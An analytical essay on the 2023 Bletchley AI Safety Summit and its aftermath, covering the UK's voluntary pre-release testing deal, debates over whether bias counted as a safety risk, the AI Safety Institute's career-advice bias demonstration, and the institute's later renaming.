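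In September 2026 Matt Clifford joined Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* described his role as dealing with governments outside North America. He meant to go on chairing ARIA, the public research agency. Chi Onwurah, by then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", and he resigned from ARIA within days, as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August.

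In 2023, Anthropic was one of three companies that promised Britain early access to their models. Clifford's job three years later is not evidence that he treated the company leniently then, but anyone who already thought the organisers were too close to the industry will feel vindicated.

### The forecast and the testing agreement up to 2026

Clifford told MPs that most observers expected the next generation of models in the summer of 2024. Companies did release better models that year, but the jump in size came later and mattered less than he had suggested. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025 and did not publish what it had cost. The company had already made large gains in mathematics and programming with o1, previewed in September 2024, which worked through problems at length before answering. Clifford was right that capabilities would rise quickly, but bigger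 training runs were only one of the reasons.

He was also only partly right about availability. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations. But withholding a model now delays the spread of similar capabilities for less time than it used to. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

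The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Hogarth had described roughly this mechanism to TIME, with a coding tool helping an attacker. On biology, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions terrorists who tried to turn language models into weapons. These precautions and attempts are reasons to worry, but they fall far short of the deaths in the 2023 headlines.

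The testing agreement has had a mixed record. Hogarth declined to tell TIME what access, if any, the Taskforce had secured by September 2023. Clifford told MPs that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute did test important models before release, including o1 in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But it still has no legal power to make a company submit a model.

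The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. An official explained that this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

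Clifford had expected commercial pressure to threaten testing, but here the pressure came from a government that had backed the agreement at Bletchley. Testing by American officials alone might even have satisfied the agreement as he described it, though it would have left Britain relying on someone else's results, which the Taskforce was meant to prevent.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would keep its early access after all. He cautioned that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Donelan had chosen a voluntary agreement because there was no time to pass a law. The institute still depended on goodwill three years later, although that was long enough to pass one.

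Better evidence of misuse has not persuaded everyone to change priorities. The AI Now Institute, which signed the open letter, argued in its June 2025 report *Artificial Power* that promises of AGI help companies to escape scrutiny, and that the public should look first at how employers, governments and others already use AI on people. The cyberattacks since 2023 are good evidence that misuse is not speculative, but they do not resolve AI Now's complaint about who gets attention in the meantime.

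## The claim that present harms were on the agenda after all

The organisers also told critics that delegates at Bletchley would discuss the harms AI was already causing. The original plan, set out by the UK government in September 2023, focused the summit on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It left bias to be addressed elsewhere, even when it came from AI "at the frontier", so biased chatbots were excluded along with biased hiring tools.

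Yet in the same document officials defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms that could be psychological or economic and could fall on individuals. Discrimination fits that definition. The organisers could therefore say later, with some justification, that they had never denied that bias was a safety problem and had only chosen to focus the summit on other things.

### From two categories of risk to three

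On 16 October the UK government published a summit programme with eight roundtables on the first day. One covered risks from "the integration of frontier AI into society", and officials listed its topics as election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequalities. They did not list job losses. Later that month the government published its discussion paper on frontier AI, which according to the AI Safety Institute (2024) treated societal impacts as one of three main areas of risk.

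On 30 October Donelan spoke at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit. She said that "some of these risks are indeed present and are causing harm today", while others might never materialise (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*). She did not say which were which. Her list of what the summit would deal with included disinformation, deepfakes and global inequalities, but not bias or jobs. The open letter came out the same day, so it can hardly have influenced the programme, which was already two weeks old.

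Earlier criticism probably explains it. On 31 October the UK government summarised what it had heard at 24 events before the summit. Participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, but they also raised bias, job losses and other problems that did not depend on frontier models. Officials replied that the new AI Safety Institute would examine "social harms like bias and disinformation". They also updated their introduction to the summit that day, but kept the two categories and the sentence leaving bias to be addressed elsewhere.

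On 13 November Donelan told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the summit had looked at three categories of risk: loss of control, misuse, and societal harms such as bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome just before the summit that the original proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the scope had widened as the government got feedback over the summer. His example of the wider scope was misinformation on a scale that might affect democratic institutions, and he did not mention bias.

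The change was partly a concession, since the organisers had meant to leave present harms to others and now gave them time on the programme, though only one roundtable in eight. It was also partly a clarification that they counted present harms as safety issues, which their definition had implied from the start. They never publicly described any of this as a concession, so their later statements sounded as if the plan had never changed.

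### What Clifford and Mian told MPs

At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, Greg Clark asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk", Clifford replied. He expected businesses and governments to build these systems into most of social and economic life, where they could make old harms much worse, perhaps enough to turn them into a different kind of problem.

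Clifford also said that he rejected "the long-term/short-term dichotomy". He argued that people should think of all the risks as short-term because the next models were due in 2024. That is a good answer to a critic who thinks frontier risks are remote. It is a much weaker answer to a critic who thinks the summit neglected people whom an algorithm had already harmed, because treating frontier risks as short-term does not give those people any more attention. This was also his personal view, and in the same answer he said that countries still disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue at all.

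Mian said that some reporting had "slightly overdone" the contrast between long-term and short-term risks. He said the division between civil society groups worried about the present and companies and technical bodies worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". The civil society groups on the guest list did not all belong to one camp, he said, and the companies also did a lot of work on bias.

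Mian had a point about who attended. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, signed a joint statement at the summit calling for regulation of existing harms. But a mixed guest list does not show what the guests discussed, and Mian himself still separated safety from other issues. He told MPs that existing regulators would handle "non-safety issues", by which he meant problems that arise when organisations use AI. A few minutes later, Clark asked whether bias in tenant-screening software was a safety matter. Mian answered that safety "includes issues that are presenting now". His two statements seem to conflict here, because this bias is a present problem that arises when organisations use AI.

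### The career-advice demonstration

Clifford's best evidence was a presentation on bias and social harms that delegates had seen. It was one of those Taskforce researchers gave to open the roundtables, "contrary to reports about us excluding this topic", he said. The researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when it received cues that the person asking was working class. Clifford thought it was "semantics" whether to call this a safety question, but said that most people in the room wanted developers to deal with it in the next generation of models.

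Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked if the committee could see the presentations, and Mian said he would reply later. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute published a summary of the method. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personality traits. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and kept the rest the same. The model played the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommended a career.

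In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. With affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, those figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because they wanted a bias with a measurable cost to the user, namely lower earnings.

The gap is very large, but it comes from one profile. The Institute did not name the model in its summary, or say how many profiles it had tried, how many times it had run each one, or whether this result was typical. It gave no average difference in earnings across the whole test. It also said it wanted to base later tests on more realistic user behaviour, which suggests some doubt about how often real teenagers would give a chatbot such cues. The Institute said the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, and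 were not "robust evaluations research".

The team had also repeated an earlier study of image generators, using the same prompts on newer models. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. Some models still produced mostly non-white faces for the prompt "a poor white person".

The demonstration is a good reply to the charge that the organisers had left bias off the agenda, because government researchers had prepared a new test of discrimination and shown it to delegates. It does not establish how common class bias is.

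### The roundtables and the Declaration

The discussions are less well documented. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries of the first day's roundtables that officials had discussed with the chairs. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the one on society. The session's description had mentioned "bias" in October but no longer did. The participants nevertheless went further than the organisers had, concluding that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability applied, and to test models in the settings where people would use them.

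Present harms came up in other sessions too. The roundtable on national policy called for action on existing as well as emerging risks, and the scientists wanted to understand the existing risks of current models. Clifford and Donelan were right that delegates had discussed present harms.

Donelan went further. After listing disinformation, bias and the effect on elections as societal harms, she told her Brookings audience that this was "something that I led on in terms of the conversation personally". On the first day she had chaired a different roundtable, on how developers should manage increasingly capable models. On the second day she chaired a discussion among ministers that included election disinformation and deepfakes, according to a second UK government paper, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summary of that session does not mention bias. Her claim is therefore accurate about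 elections, which she turned to in her next sentence, but nothing in the published record supports it for bias.

The Bletchley Declaration is similarly uneven. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories noted that organisations were already using AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and that this carried significant risks. They recognised that fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" needed attention, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with them. This language is stronger than critics might have expected from a summit about frontier AI.

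But the signatories welcomed work on these issues "in existing fora", and then turned to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI. Their agenda of shared research, testing and risk-based policies addresses those frontier risks. They made no comparable plan for bias, and the declaration does not use the words "discrimination" or "jobs".

### A chatbot and a scoring algorithm

The chatbot in the demonstration was within the summit's scope because it ran on a large general-purpose model, while the benefits-fraud algorithm was outside it because it did one narrow task. Both could treat people worse for being poor or disabled. The benefits algorithm had more immediate power over people, since it could lead an official to suspect someone who was waiting for money.

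A critic who complained about biased algorithms and heard that bias was on the agenda could easily have missed this distinction. Most of the examples in the open letter, such as credit profiling and predictive policing, are much more like the benefits algorithm than the chatbot. Schaake's roundtable came closest to including such systems when it recommended research into "governments' own systems".

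The reply is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' other argument, that the summit should leave bias to other forums to avoid duplicating their work. If that was a sufficient reason to leave bias out, the organisers should not have given it a roundtable. Donelan used both arguments in a single answer at Brookings.

The most charitable way to reconcile them is to divide the work by type of system, so that Bletchley would cover every serious risk from frontier models, including bias, while regulators and other forums covered the same harms from all other software. There is a practical case for this. Clifford told MPs that "safety has to happen at the model layer", because a small company that builds a product on OpenAI's model cannot be expected to make that model safe. If the developer stops the model from steering working-class teenagers away from diplomacy, every product built on it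 may improve.

This is a sensible division, but it differs from the one the organisers published in September, which sent the societal risks of frontier models to other forums as well. This division also leaves the benefits claimant dependent on how well the domestic regulators do their job.

### Reactions from people who were there

Twelve civil society organisations and individuals who attended the summit signed the joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. Schaake signed it too. She had chaired the session that the organisers could point to, but she still thought governments needed to put regulation of current harms first. The signatories wanted mandatory independent testing, legal liability and new powers to punish violations. They also warned against treating safety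 as "a purely scientific endeavor" for the laboratory, because a system's effects depend on the institution using it.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was somewhat happier. The center, a digital rights group, took part in the summit and signed the statement. She said at Brookings that her side had been "pleasantly surprised" to hear delegates acknowledge current issues, but she still considered the focus on highly capable models "overly narrow", since "many models that are extremely simple can wreak havoc on people's lives now". She also worried that people who accepted the wider risks kept turning to technical fixes, when a hospital can misuse even a well-tested model if its staff do not understand it.

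Chinasa Okolo, the Brookings researcher who interviewed Donelan, had given opening remarks at one of the morning roundtables. She used them to raise the treatment of data labellers and content moderators, many of them in poorer countries, and later compared their situation to colonial extraction. Her example is difficult for the organisers because companies rely on this labour to build frontier models, so even a summit concerned only with frontier AI could have covered it. None of the first day's summaries mentions these workers.

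The most prominent dissent came from the United States, which had signed the Declaration. On the afternoon of 1 November, Vice-President Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action. She then described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether such harms were not existential for the people affected. She said safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

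Harris's use of "existential" is more rhetoric than argument, because preparing for the loss of a healthcare plan is different from preparing for human extinction. But the pensioner and the prisoner could both have been harmed without a frontier model being involved, so her definition of safety covered people whom the Bletchley definition missed. When Clark asked whether the British institute would guide regulators on matters such as algorithmic discrimination, as Harris had said the American one would, Mian said it was probably slightly too early to give a definitive answer.

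### What became of the commitment

The organisers had promised to keep working on social harms through the new Institute. In her AI Fringe speech, Donelan said Rumman Chowdhury would drive this work. Chowdhury was a credible choice, having led Twitter's team on ethics, transparency and accountability in machine learning, as Computer Weekly noted. The arrangement was short-lived. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* an agreement with Chowdhury to find other ways of collaborating, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects.

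The government continued the societal impacts work under Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, but the emphasis was already shifting. That same month the Institute said it would build on its bias research with a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning how AI affects people's minds and beliefs.

A year later the government openly dropped the commitment on bias. On 14 February 2025 the Labour Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. His department said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the Institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with his own report of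 the previous February, which listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing.

Birtwistle told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Sunak had promised that the Institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to Chi Onwurah ten days after the announcement. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and responsible to use. The government had returned to the argument of September 2023, that somebody else was handling the problem. Both schemes may be useful, but neither gives a regulator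 any new power.

The AI Security Institute still does some work on present harms. In July 2025 it said it had set up a Societal Resilience team in response to problems that included chatbots influencing young people towards self-harm. By mid-2026 it was also studying how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. Bias was not among its listed research questions, but its researchers could perhaps repeat the career-advice test as a study of influence, since it concerns whether a chatbot discourages poorer teenagers from becoming diplomats.
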